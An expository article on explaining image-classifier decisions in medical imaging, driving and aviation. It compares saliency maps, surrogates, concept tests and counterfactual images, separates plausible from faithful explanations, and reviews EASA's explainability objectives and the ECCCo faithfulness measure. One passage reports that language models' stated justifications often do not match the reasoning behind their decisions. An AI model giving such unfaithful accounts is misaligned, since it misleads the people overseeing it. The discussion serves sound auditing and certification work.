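# Explaining image-recognition decisions in safety-critical systems: plausible explanations, faithful explanations and counterfactual images

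## Image classifiers and the ways their decisions are explained

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture, or a region of one, to a class such as "pneumonia" or "pedestrian". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers adjusted during training rather than from rules written by a programmer. Hospitals use classifiers to sort X-rays, carmakers use them in emergency braking, and aerospace companies are developing them to find runways. When a classifier makes a mistake, or when somebody has to decide whether to rely on it, the people responsible want to know why it gave its answer. The reason isn't written in the code, so researchers have developed methods that try to supply one afterwards.

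### From pixels to a decision

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has a little over three million numbers, which give the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer outputs one score per class, called a logit. A logit can be any number, and a higher one favours the class. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the correct labels for thousands of images and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This procedure does not specify which part of the picture the network should use.

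For a yes-or-no task such as "collapsed lung or not", one logit *z* is enough, and the logistic function turns it into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of −2 gives 0.12. With several classes, the softmax function converts the logits by dividing *e* to the power of each logit by the sum of those terms over all classes, so that the outputs add up to 1. People call these outputs probabilities, but engineers have to check separately whether 88 out of 100 patients with an output of 0.88 are actually ill.

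A threshold turns the probability into a decision. If a hospital flags every film that scores 0.5 or more, the film with a logit of −2 passes as normal. If the hospital lowers the threshold to 0.05, it flags the same film, although the network has not changed. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that tuned the threshold for use without a radiologist. The tools caught over 99% of abnormal films (their sensitivity) but cleared only 28% to 67% of normal ones (their specificity), so at the low end 72 of every 100 normal films still go to a human.

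Each possible image is a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. The threshold divides this space into regions, and the surface between two regions is the decision boundary. With a threshold of 0.5, the boundary consists of all the images whose logit is exactly 0. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the score of an image *x* as *f*(*x*). If an image starts with a positive score, an edited version has crossed the boundary once its score drops below zero. Sometimes changes to a few pixel values, too small for people to perceive, are enough to alter the class. Researchers call an image altered in this way an adversarial example.

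### Three safety-critical tasks

A recognition task is safety-critical when a wrong answer can lead to injury or death. These tasks differ a good deal in how a wrong answer causes harm and how much time anyone has to step in.

A chest X-ray classifier leaves the most time to review a decision, provided that somebody reviews it. In 2022 Oxipit obtained European clearance for ChestLink. *First autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*, in The Verge, reports that the tool sends out reports by itself on X-rays in which it finds no abnormalities and passes the rest to a radiologist. If it wrongly clears an X-ray, no radiologist may ever look at it. British law does not yet allow autonomous reporting. Nash and colleagues note that the radiation regulations require a human operator to sign the report.

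Headline accuracy is a poor measure of danger. A systematic review, *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (2026), describes an emergency-department sample in which 99.7% of a tool's negative results for pneumothorax (collapsed lung) were correct. Only 4 of the 346 films showed a pneumothorax, and the tool missed one of the four.

A network can also score well by relying on the wrong feature. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall, so the tube and the diagnosis tend to appear together in hospital archives. A network can then score well by detecting the tube. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) calls the tube a typical shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the task. Such a model does worst on patients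 who have not yet been treated, for whom its accuracy matters most. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) mentions studies reporting that the marks hospitals put on their films can also serve as shortcuts.

A pedestrian detector has seconds to locate and classify a person. It does this by marking out regions of the scene and classifying each one. In March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last moments before the crash from the car's data. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system classified her as a vehicle. Over the next 4.4 seconds, the label switched between "other",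 "vehicle" and "bicycle". The system never labelled her a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but another design rule delayed braking for one second.

The Tempe crash is an imperfect example of image recognition because those labels came from radar and lidar (laser ranging), not from the car's eleven cameras. It is still instructive because even a perfect account of the classifier would have left out the discarded positions and the suppressed braking, which contributed heavily to the crash.

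Ordinary cars must perform the same task. A 2024 US rule required new light vehicles to have automatic emergency braking for pedestrians from September 2029. In November 2026 the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed a two-year delay, citing tests in which the systems performed poorly at high speeds and in low light (CollisionWeek, *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline*, 2026). Braking when nothing is in the way is also a hazard. Truck drivers have complained to regulators that the shadow of an overpass set off emergency stops (Land Line, *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*, 2026).

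The runway detector is still in development. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a landing system with three stages. A detector draws a box around the runway, and a second network finds key points such as its four corners. A geometric calculation, which need not involve machine learning, then derives the aircraft's position from those points. An error in the box therefore carries through to the position.

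The system's operating domain, meaning the conditions in which it is supposed to work, runs from 6,000 to 280 metres before the landing threshold and within 3 degrees either side of the runway's line. It covers only good weather and runways with the standard striped threshold markings. An airliner at its usual approach speed of about 70 metres a second covers that distance in about 80 seconds. The dataset holds around 110,000 images, all from virtual globes and flight simulators because real footage is scarce. A detector trained on them could therefore come to rely on rendering quirks that real runways don't have.

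### Closed models and unintelligible ones

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes two reasons for calling a model a black box. The model may be proprietary, so that outsiders cannot inspect it, or it may be too complicated for any human to understand. Publishing the weights solves only the first problem, because people still cannot understand a complicated model by reading millions of numbers.

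Secrecy limits the methods available. An explainer without access to the network's internals can only submit images and record the outputs, which may or may not include probabilities. Every method then has to change the input, for instance by covering a patch of the image, and measure whether the output changes. An explainer with the weights can also compute gradients, which show how fast the score would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter. A single backward calculation through the network yields all three million values. Without the weights, an explainer can only estimate them from many queries.

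How much this matters is in dispute. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that explanations based on outputs alone are frequently misleading and can fail to identify which input features caused the output. They want auditors to have access to the system's internals, training data and documentation. For the X-ray classifier, the training data may be the most useful of these, because an auditor could notice the chest drains in the training films. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for query access, because the result of a query is guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That is true, but only for the images that somebody submitted. A gradient is also exact, but it describes only very small changes around one image, and erasing a chest drain is a larger change than that.

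### Six kinds of explanation

The six kinds of explanation below are usually post hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the classifier has been trained. If a classifier labels a chest X-ray "collapsed lung" and the X-ray shows both the collapsed lung and a drain, a doctor will want to know which of the two produced the label.

A saliency map is a heat map laid over the film to mark the pixels that supposedly mattered most to the network's decision. Many methods compute it from gradients or by enlarging the activity of a late layer to the size of the image. A hot patch over the tube would make the doctor suspicious, but the map may not separate the tube from the edge of the lung where the two are adjacent. The map also doesn't show how the network used the pixels it marks. Rudin gives the example of a husky photograph whose maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute"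 look essentially the same.

A local surrogate model is a simple model that approximates the classifier's behaviour for slight variations of one image. LIME divides the image into patches, hides different combinations of them, records the classifier's score each time and fits a weighted sum to the results. The weights are then used to rank the patches. SHAP uses a method from game theory to divide the score among the patches according to how much each adds, on average, across many combinations. Both methods can work from the classifier's outputs alone.

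Similar examples are a more familiar kind of evidence to doctors. The method retrieves training films that the network represents similarly to the new one, or prototypes, which are typical members of a class. If all the retrieved films show drains, the network may have relied on the drain, but the films presumably all show collapsed lungs too, so the doctor has to guess which similarity influenced the decision.

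Some explanations test whether a classifier's score depends on a concept that a person has named, such as "chest drain". A researcher collects chest X-rays with and without a drain, finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates the two groups, and measures how the classifier's score changes along that direction. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) mentions a zebra's stripes as another such concept. The method requires access to the network's internals and can only test concepts that someone has thought to name.

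A counterfactual image is a copy of the original image, edited as little as possible to make the classifier give a different answer. If removing only the tube from the film changes the answer from "collapsed lung" to "normal", the doctor has good reason to suspect that the classifier is using the tube as a shortcut. In an example from Delaney and colleagues, a self-driving car mistakes a round red postbox for a red traffic light, and the counterfactual is that it would not have made the mistake if the postbox had been square. A separate generative model usually keeps the edited picture realistic.

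Written reasons come from vision-language models, networks that take in images and produce text. Related text is already entering radiology. Aidoc (2026), a medical AI company, announced in June that the US Food and Drug Administration had granted "Breakthrough Device" status to a tool that drafts reports on chest X-rays. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (2026) summarises a large study in which reviewers accepted 70.5% of AI-written reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. A reviewer can check these reports against the image because they describe what it shows, but has nothing to check a network's stated reason for choosing a label against. Casper and colleagues note that the justifications language models give for their decisions tend not to match the reasoning that produced those decisions.

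### One decision or the whole model

Most of these methods explain a single decision, but a hospital choosing a product wants to know whether the classifier relies on drains in general. One counterfactual image cannot show this. Repeating the edit on a thousand films would show how often it changes the label, but that rate might not hold for kinds of patient missing from the sample. Concept methods extend to the whole model more easily, because a researcher can average the effect of "chest drain" over a class of films. Even a single film may have more than one correct explanation, because removing the tube and re-expanding the lung might each be enough to change the label. Bender and colleagues therefore recommend generating several different counterfactuals for each image.

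Another approach is to build a simpler model that imitates the classifier on all inputs. Rudin objects that if the simpler model agrees with the classifier 90% of the time, it is wrong about one decision in ten, and the user does not know which one. She recommends dropping post hoc explanation for high-stakes decisions and using models that people can understand directly. She grants that interpretability is much harder to define for images, where deep networks have greatly improved performance, but argues that designers can build some forms of it into these networks without losing accuracy. Most image classifiers in use are not built this way, so the demand for post hoc explanations remains.

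### Plausible and faithful

An explanation's plausibility is how convincing people find it, and its faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model's decision depended on. For example, an employer might reject a job applicant because of her age but say that she lacked experience. That explanation may be plausible to everyone who hears it, but it is unfaithful. Someone might discover this by learning that the employer had hired a younger applicant with no more experience, but not by listening to the explanation more carefully.

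The doctor with the X-ray is in the same position. An edited X-ray showing a re-expanded lung looks right to her because that is what she would have looked for herself. One with a smudge where the tube used to be looks like a software fault, but it may be the accurate explanation. Bender and colleagues consider a poor image that correctly reveals the features a model used more valuable than a good image that does not. People can judge plausibility at a glance, but testing faithfulness requires experiments on the model, so it is tempting to treat plausibility as evidence of faithfulness. Can a plausible explanation substitute for a faithful one when the safety of a patient, a pedestrian or an aircraft depends on the model's decision?

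## Who needs an explanation, and of what

Whether a plausible explanation is good enough depends on what its recipient will do with it. An explanation may lead an engineer to retrain a network or a pilot to abandon a landing. The two have different questions about the same decision, and the pilot has much less time, so a method that suits the engineer may be useless to the pilot.

It makes sense to write the requirement for an explanation before choosing a method, because an engineer who starts with saliency maps is likely to write a requirement that saliency maps already meet. A usable requirement specifies who will receive the explanation, what question it must answer, which output it concerns and when it is needed. It also includes a test that a convincing but false explanation would fail.

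### Five recipients

The times in this table are rough, and they vary between a hospital, a car and an aircraft.

| Recipient | Question | Time available | Result of a convincing but false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which features does the model use, and where does it fail? | Days to months | She repairs the wrong fault and leaves a shortcut in the product |
| Certifier | Does the system behave as specified throughout its operating domain? | Months, before approval | A fault enters service in every copy of the product |
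| Operator (pilot, driver, radiologist) | Should I act on this output? | Seconds in a cockpit or car, minutes at a reading desk | He follows a wrong output or overrides a correct one |
| Accident investigator | What sequence of events led to the accident, and what would have prevented it? | Months, if the data survive | The remedy addresses the wrong cause and the accident happens again |
| Affected person | Why did this happen to me, and can I contest it? | Weeks or longer, afterwards | She drops a justified complaint or contests the wrong point |

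The operator often needs an explanation soonest and has the least time to check it. A pilot can't run experiments on a neural network during a landing approach, so the developer and certifier have to verify beforehand that the explanations she will receive are accurate.

### Two kinds of explainability

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set out these needs in unusual detail. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, lists objectives for applicants, the companies that seek approval for a system. The objectives are guidance rather than law. One of the paper's use cases, a visual landing guidance system, is a good model for the runway detector.

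EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It distinguishes two kinds by audience. Development and post-operations explainability is for engineers, certifiers, maintenance staff and accident investigators, who want a detailed view of the model's inner workings to trace causes from input to output, find biases and learn where the model stops working. Operational explainability is for end users such as pilots and air traffic controllers, who want to anticipate what the system will do and understand what it has done.

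EASA also expects operational explanations to help build the end user's trust. A false explanation can build trust just as well as a true one, so trust is a poor measure of an explanation's success. EASA partly recognises this problem when it points out that an explanation warning of a malfunction will not increase trust in the system, although a pilot needs it.

EASA's four groups of people who receive explanations do not include passengers or other affected people. This omission is defensible in a paper about certifying equipment, since passengers don't operate it, and European law covers explanations to affected people separately, in the AI Act and the data-protection regulation (GDPR). But an applicant who works only from EASA's list will not write a requirement to give these people explanations.

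### Assurance before explanation

EASA makes learning assurance a precondition of explainability. Learning assurance is the planned work that gives confidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in the training process, and that the model performs well on new data and under disturbance. It covers choosing and labelling data, training and testing the model, and transferring it to the aircraft's hardware. EASA considers explainability impractical without that confidence, and explaining why a badly trained detector missed a runway would not make the detector fit for use in flight.

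This is somewhat circular, because EASA also wants explanation methods to support learning assurance, for instance by revealing bias. In practice, engineers can alternate between the two: they measure performance, use explanations to look for shortcuts, correct the data and measure again. EASA also concedes that its assurance process may not make complex models such as neural networks transparent enough. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the report of a joint project by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, set out to identify which gaps in learning assurance, "if any", explanation techniques could fill.

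### Needs, methods and monitoring: EXP-01 to EXP-08

EASA numbers its explainability objectives from EXP-01 to EXP-19. Under EXP-01, the applicant lists everyone other than the end user who needs explanations at any stage of the system's life, with their roles and expected expertise. Under EXP-02, the applicant states what each of them needs. At a minimum, the explanations should strengthen the link between input and output, help detect remaining bias, and help show that the system has no unintended behaviour. The applicant rightly names and documents its methods only after this, under EXP-03.

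The methods may explain the model as a whole or a single output. For single outputs, EASA mentions local approximation, activation visualisation and saliency maps. It doesn't mention counterfactual images, but it calls the list illustrative and expects it to change with research. An applicant could therefore propose counterfactual images if they meet the needs EASA has already set out.

EXP-04 to EXP-08 concern warnings more than reasons. The system should:

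- indicate how confident it is in its output, using measurements or a calculation of uncertainty (EXP-04);
- monitor whether its inputs are within the operating domain, in both range and distribution (EXP-05);
- monitor whether its outputs stay within the specified performance limits and level of confidence (EXP-06 and EXP-07);
- pass the results of this monitoring to the recorder (EXP-08).

EXP-05's reference to distribution matters for images because a simple range check would pass a photograph taken in fog. Every pixel still has a brightness between 0 and 255, even though the runway detector's operating domain covers only good weather. A monitor has to detect that the picture as a whole is unlike the training images. A low-confidence warning or an alert that the aircraft has left the operating domain does not show which features the network relied on, but it may be all that a pilot can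 use.

### What the recorder must keep: EXP-09

Under EASA's EXP-09, the applicant should record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards and provide a way to retrieve them. EASA separates three uses of these data. The airline monitors whether its crews are using the system safely. The manufacturer looks for gradual changes, such as incoming images drifting away from those assumed during design. Official investigators reconstruct accidents and serious incidents to prevent more of them, not to establish individual responsibility.

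Recording should start automatically no later than the system does, and continue for as long as it operates. For routine monitoring, the data should show the nature, time and severity of each deviation from expected behaviour, and let analysts follow trends. After an accident, the data should let investigators accurately reconstruct inputs and outputs in chronological order, see when communication or cooperation between the crew and the system broke down, and identify any unexpected behaviour relevant to the accident. On an aircraft, the recorder needs memory that survives a crash and keeps its contents for a long time without power. Investigators also need tools to convert the data into a readable form.

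The Tempe crash shows why it is useful to log more than the final brake command. If the log had contained only that command, the NTSB would have had several plausible explanations and could not have told from the log which was correct.

For the runway detector, the recorder should keep the result of each of the three processing stages as well as the whole system's inputs and outputs, because a fault in the final position may come from any stage. It should keep the original frames because an investigator has to run the network again to find out whether a different image would have produced a different box. A colour frame of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels is about 3.1 megabytes at one byte per value. At an assumed ten frames a second, an 80-second approach produces about 2.5 gigabytes. Ordinary photo compression would reduce this greatly, but it alters pixel values, which could change the network's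 output, so lossless storage is safer.

### What the pilot receives: EXP-10 to EXP-19

For end users, the applicant first decides which outputs need an explanation (EXP-10). Explanations should then have five attributes.

*Clarity* means that the user perceives the explanation correctly and understands it in the context of the task (EXP-11).

An explanation is *relevant* if the user can judge from it whether the system's decision or action is appropriate (EXP-12). EASA suggests including the system's goal, the circumstances it took into account, the sources of its data, and the steps or weights behind the result.

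An explanation's *level of abstraction* is the amount of detail it gives (EXP-13). Novices may need more detail than experienced users, and everyone needs less in an emergency. If the display is adjustable, users should be able to choose the level themselves (EXP-14).

*Timeliness* covers both when an explanation appears (EXP-15) and whether the user can ask for more (EXP-16). If a system can lower the landing gear, it should tell the crew before it does, because the gear changes how the aircraft flies. EASA sees no benefit in real-time explanations in time-critical situations. At 70 metres a second, a pilot who looks at a heat map for five seconds travels 350 metres. At the near end of the runway detector's operating domain, 280 metres before the threshold, she is four seconds from reaching it.

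In objective EXP-17, EASA asks the applicant to ensure that the explanation of each relevant output is valid. It neither defines validity nor provides a means of compliance, its term for an accepted way of showing that an applicant has met an objective. Several other objectives also lack a means of compliance, but most of those are easier to check. For example, an assessor can see whether the list of stakeholders exists. Validity is the only one of the five attributes without a means of compliance, and it is the one closest to faithfulness.

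EASA has a reasonable defence, since explanation methods are still being researched and a test fixed in 2024 might have favoured a bad one. The gap also extends beyond explanations. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives for the operating domain. Arguably, relevance also already requires accuracy, since a false explanation won't help a pilot judge a decision.

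An applicant cannot establish an explanation's relevance by testing it only on successful approaches. Suppose that pilots watch 50 approaches in which the detector marks the right runway, each with the explanation "threshold markings found", although the network has used the grass beside the runway. The pilots correctly accept all 50 results and rate the explanation as clear and useful, so the false explanation passes the trial. To catch the false explanation, the trial has to include cases in which the detector is wrong, and someone has to test separately whether the network depends on the markings.

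The last two objectives also concern monitoring. User training should include procedures for responding to the operating-domain and confidence monitors (EXP-18), and the system should report unsafe operating conditions early enough for the user to act (EXP-19).

### From assistance to no user at all

EASA's levels of AI describe how much authority the system has. At Level 1A, the system only adds to what a person perceives, for example by improving the display of nearby traffic. EASA asks for no new explanations at this level, because the existing rules for cockpit displays apply. A runway detector that only draws a box on a screen would probably be Level 1A. The exemption seems generous, since a box around the wrong strip of tarmac can mislead a pilot about as much as spoken advice can.

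At Level 1B the system helps a person decide, for instance by recommending that the crew continue or abandon the approach, and the crew needs an explanation to judge the recommendation. At Level 2A the system carries out agreed tasks, such as configuring the aircraft for landing. The pilots oversee it and can override it, so they need feedback on what it has decided and done. At Level 2B the system shares its assessment of the situation and adjusts the plan with the crew, so explanations also have to support negotiation.

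At Level 3A a person supervises remotely, perhaps watching several aircraft, and intervenes only when necessary. The explanation has to give someone who wasn't following the flight enough information to decide whether to override the system. At Level 3B there is no end user, so operational explainability no longer applies, but EASA still expects development and post-operations explainability at every level. Because nobody can catch an error during the flight, more depends on what the certifier learned beforehand and what the investigator can recover afterwards.

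### The proposed rules and what followed

In November 2025 EASA moved from guidance towards regulation with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. EASA describes the notice as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) lists AI assurance, human factors and ethics as the notice's main subjects.

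Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports EASA's statements that operational explainability is a key element and that organisations must keep traceable records for oversight and investigations. EASA's public summaries of the proposal do not define a valid explanation or describe a test for one. Unless the final rules provide a test, applicants will have to devise one and persuade EASA to accept it.

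EASA's proposal does not permit certified systems to keep learning during operation; manufacturers have to introduce new versions through a controlled, documented process. An investigator can therefore obtain the exact network that was on the aircraft. If the network had kept adjusting its weights after the accident, an investigator testing it later might be explaining a different model.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter position. It told Halldale that black-box systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. In the concept paper, EASA accepts that it may be impossible to explain a model completely, and wants applicants to reduce the remaining risk by other means. Taken literally, the pilots' standard would exclude most neural networks that process images. EASA's position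 is easier to apply, but it only works if applicants admit which parts of the model they cannot explain, and a plausible explanation makes them less likely to do so.

The proposal was still unfinished in September 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3 and to operations where the end user may be remote or absent.

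In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asked for explanations that fit "the safety and operational context". It also suggested that authorities ask which evidence they can review directly and which needs independent assessment. That question makes sense for explanations because a certifier who sees only examples chosen by the applicant is judging whether the explanations are plausible, not whether they are faithful.

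### How driving differs

EASA can assume a trained user. It counts what pilots learn beforehand as "latent explainability", because they can use it to interpret the system's behaviour in flight. Most drivers get no comparable training, and pedestrians get none. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) includes pedestrians and other road users among the people who need explanations, alongside passengers, developers, regulators, accident investigators and insurers. This list is broader than EASA's and includes people the system can injure even though they never chose to use it.

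Research on drivers has focused on the content and timing of short messages. In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2015) tested messages in a driving simulator with automatic braking. Messages that only described the action, such as "the car is braking", led to poor driving. Drivers preferred messages that gave the reason, such as "obstacle ahead", and drove better with them. Drivers who received both drove most safely but had more negative feelings. In *Look Who's Talking Now!*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) found that trust was higher when the explanation came before the car acted than when it came afterwards.

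These results agree with EASA's advice to keep explanations brief and to give them before an action that affects the user. They also show why user preference alone can't determine what explanations are required, since the drivers in the first study drove most safely with messages that annoyed them. Neither experiment measured whether a neural network had based its decision on the stated reason. An "obstacle ahead" message can help a driver if there is an obstacle, even if the network reacted to its shadow, but a developer needs to know that the network reacted to the shadow.

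### A requirement sheet for the runway detector

Suppose the runway detector is a Level 1B system. It marks the runway on a display and recommends whether to continue or abandon the approach, and the pilots decide. For each recipient, the sheet below gives one criterion that an independent team could check. The figures are examples and do not come from EASA; a real applicant would derive them from its safety assessment.

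| Recipient | Question | What the recipient gets | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Does the detector use the runway or something that merely accompanies it? | A list of the features that affect detection, with the size of each effect | Engineers plant a known shortcut in each of 20 test versions of the network; the method identifies at least 19 |
| Certifier | Does the answer hold throughout the operating domain, and on real footage? | Results for each band of distance, angle and lighting, with simulated and real images kept apart | No band is empty, and an independent team reproduces every reported rate to within one percentage point |
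| Pilot | Can I rely on this recommendation now? | One of three fixed messages: runway confirmed, low confidence, or outside operating conditions | The message appears within one second and matches the true condition in all 300 simulated approaches, 100 of which contain a fault |
| Accident investigator | Which stage failed, and does the failure recur with the same images? | Original frames, the output of each stage, monitor alerts, crew actions and the software version, all with times | Using only the recorder and the archived software, an independent team reproduces every box to within one pixel |
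| Affected person | Did the detector contribute to the accident, and how does anyone know? | A plain account that separates established causes from open questions | Every causal statement refers to a recorded event or a repeatable test, and at least 8 of 10 lay readers can say which causes remain uncertain |

The pilot's criterion sounds stricter than it is. If the true rate of wrong messages is *p*, and the approaches are independent of each other, the chance of seeing no wrong message in 300 approaches is

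$$(1-p)^{300}$$

The probability of a perfect result falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. A perfect result would therefore show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one message in a hundred is wrong, and only for approaches like those in the simulator. An applicant who needs to show an error rate below one in a thousand has to run about 3,000 approaches without a mistake.

The sheet also narrows the choice of method. Counterfactual images could help the developer search for shortcuts, the certifier examine weak parts of the operating domain, and the investigator test what would have changed the result on the day. During an approach, the pilot needs a reliable warning and has no use for counterfactual images. The affected person might find an edited picture the easiest part of the account to understand, but she cannot test it and would have to rely on someone else's test.

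## Why a convincing explanation can be wrong about the model

Radiologists can judge each other's explanations fairly well by what they know about the disease, because they learned the same medicine. A neural network learned only from images and labels, so it may reach the same diagnosis based on something a radiologist would never consider.

### Two qualities that researchers had confused

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for strictly separating plausibility from faithfulness. They were writing about language processing, a field in which many researchers treated the two as the same or didn't say which one they were measuring.

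Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a program with an extra component that writes a reason for each decision. Developers train this component on reasons that people wrote, so it learns to write similar ones. Nothing in the training requires those reasons to match how the program decided. In a second example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that she believes is the model's real reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here; a baffling one would at least make her hesitate.

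They conclude that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject scoring explanations against reasons that people have marked as correct, since an explanation of a wrong decision ought to differ from a person's reasons for the right one.

An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heat map highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the maps that highlight words, reject those that highlight punctuation, and do better at their task, although the highlighted text plays no part in producing the output.

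The same standard applies to the directly understandable models that Rudin recommends. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs verification, and mention that later studies cast doubt on one kind of network component that researchers had considered readable.

An explanation probably can't be perfectly faithful. It is simpler than the model, so it leaves something out, and a critic can always find an input on which it doesn't match the model. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness, for a particular model and task or for a group of similar inputs. The developer's criterion for the runway detector, to identify at least 19 of 20 planted shortcuts, is one such graded standard.

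### Three sevens from one nine

Jacovi and Goldberg left open exactly how to measure faithfulness. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) proposed a measure for counterfactuals in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, after first showing why a simpler test fails. They trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, until it labelled over 90% of test images correctly. Then they took a 9 that the network recognised and used three methods to turn it into a 7.

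The Wachter method, which takes its name from a 2017 article by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, looks for the nearest image with the target label. *CounterFlow* (2026) gives the objective as

$$x' = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x', x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y^{+}$$

where *x* is the original image, *d* is a distance, *f*(*x′*) is the class that the network assigns to the edited image, and *y⁺* is the target class. The result was almost indistinguishable from the original 9. As *CounterFlow* points out, an image that satisfies this objective is an adversarial example.

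The Schut method changes pixels greedily until the network assigns high confidence to the new label, on the assumption that high-confidence images are realistic. That assumption requires the network's confidence to be well calibrated, and this network's was not. The image the method produced also looked like an adversarial example.

REVISE uses a generator, in this case a variational autoencoder, which compresses images into short codes and rebuilds them. REVISE searches these codes instead of the pixels, so every candidate is an image the generator can produce. The REVISE image looked much more like a 7 than the others did.

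The network gave all three pictures a very high probability of being a 7, so the label flip, which many papers call "validity" or "fidelity", can't show which picture best explains the network. REVISE's picture is the most attractive, but its generator learned what sevens look like from the training images, not from the classifier. Altmeyer and colleagues say methods like this move the task of learning realistic explanations from the model to the generator.

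### The true distribution and the learned one

Their definitions use probability distributions over images. A distribution over sevens gives a high probability to images that resemble ordinary sevens and almost none to random speckle. In their notation, a counterfactual *x′* is plausible if it could have come from the true distribution of the target class:

$$x' \sim p(x \mid y^{+})$$

It is faithful if it could have come from the distribution that the model has learned for that class, where θ stands for the model's weights:

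$$x' \sim p_{\theta}(x \mid y^{+})$$

The first distribution consists of sevens as people write them. The second consists of images that the network scores highly as sevens, which may include some that no person would call a digit.

An ordinary classifier doesn't draw pictures, so Altmeyer and colleagues extract samples from it indirectly. They define the energy *E* of an image as the negative of its logit for the target class, so that a high logit means low energy. They start from a random image and repeatedly move it towards lower energy, with a little random noise *r* at each step:

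$$x_{j+1} = x_j - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\nabla_x E_{\theta}(x_j \mid y^{+}) + \epsilon\, r_j$$

Here ε sets the size of the step. After 500 steps they treat the result as a sample from the learned distribution. The unfaithfulness of a counterfactual is its average distance from *n* such samples:

$$\text{unfaithfulness}(x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{dist}(x', \hat{x}_i)$$

Implausibility is calculated the same way, but with real training images of the target class instead of the samples. Lower scores are better on both measures. The procedure needs gradients, so in practice it requires access to the network's weights.

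The measure has a mathematical weakness. Adding the same amount to every class's logit leaves the softmax outputs unchanged, even if the amount varies from image to image. Two networks could therefore give identical probabilities for every possible image and still have different energies, and so different "learned" distributions. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a common working assumption that a method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently although they make the same decisions. By that standard, the unfaithfulness score partly depends on something that affects no decision.

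### ECCCo and its results

ECCCo, the method Altmeyer and colleagues propose, searches without a generator for an image that minimises the sum of four terms. The first is the classification error for the target class, the second is the distance from the original image, and the third is the energy, which pulls the image towards what the network has learned. The fourth is an uncertainty penalty that grows with the number of labels the classifier can't rule out for the image. Conformal prediction, a technique that uses held-out data, identifies those labels.

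The table compares ECCCo with two of the earlier methods. The housing figures come from tabular data about California, not images. An ensemble is a group of networks whose outputs are averaged, and a joint energy model learns both to classify examples and to generate them.

| Data and model | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, simple network | Wachter | 0.247 | 0.344 |
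| | REVISE | 0.248 | 0.301 |
| | ECCCo | 0.243 | 0.420 |
| California housing, ensemble of ordinary networks | Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| California housing, ensemble of joint energy models | Wachter | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

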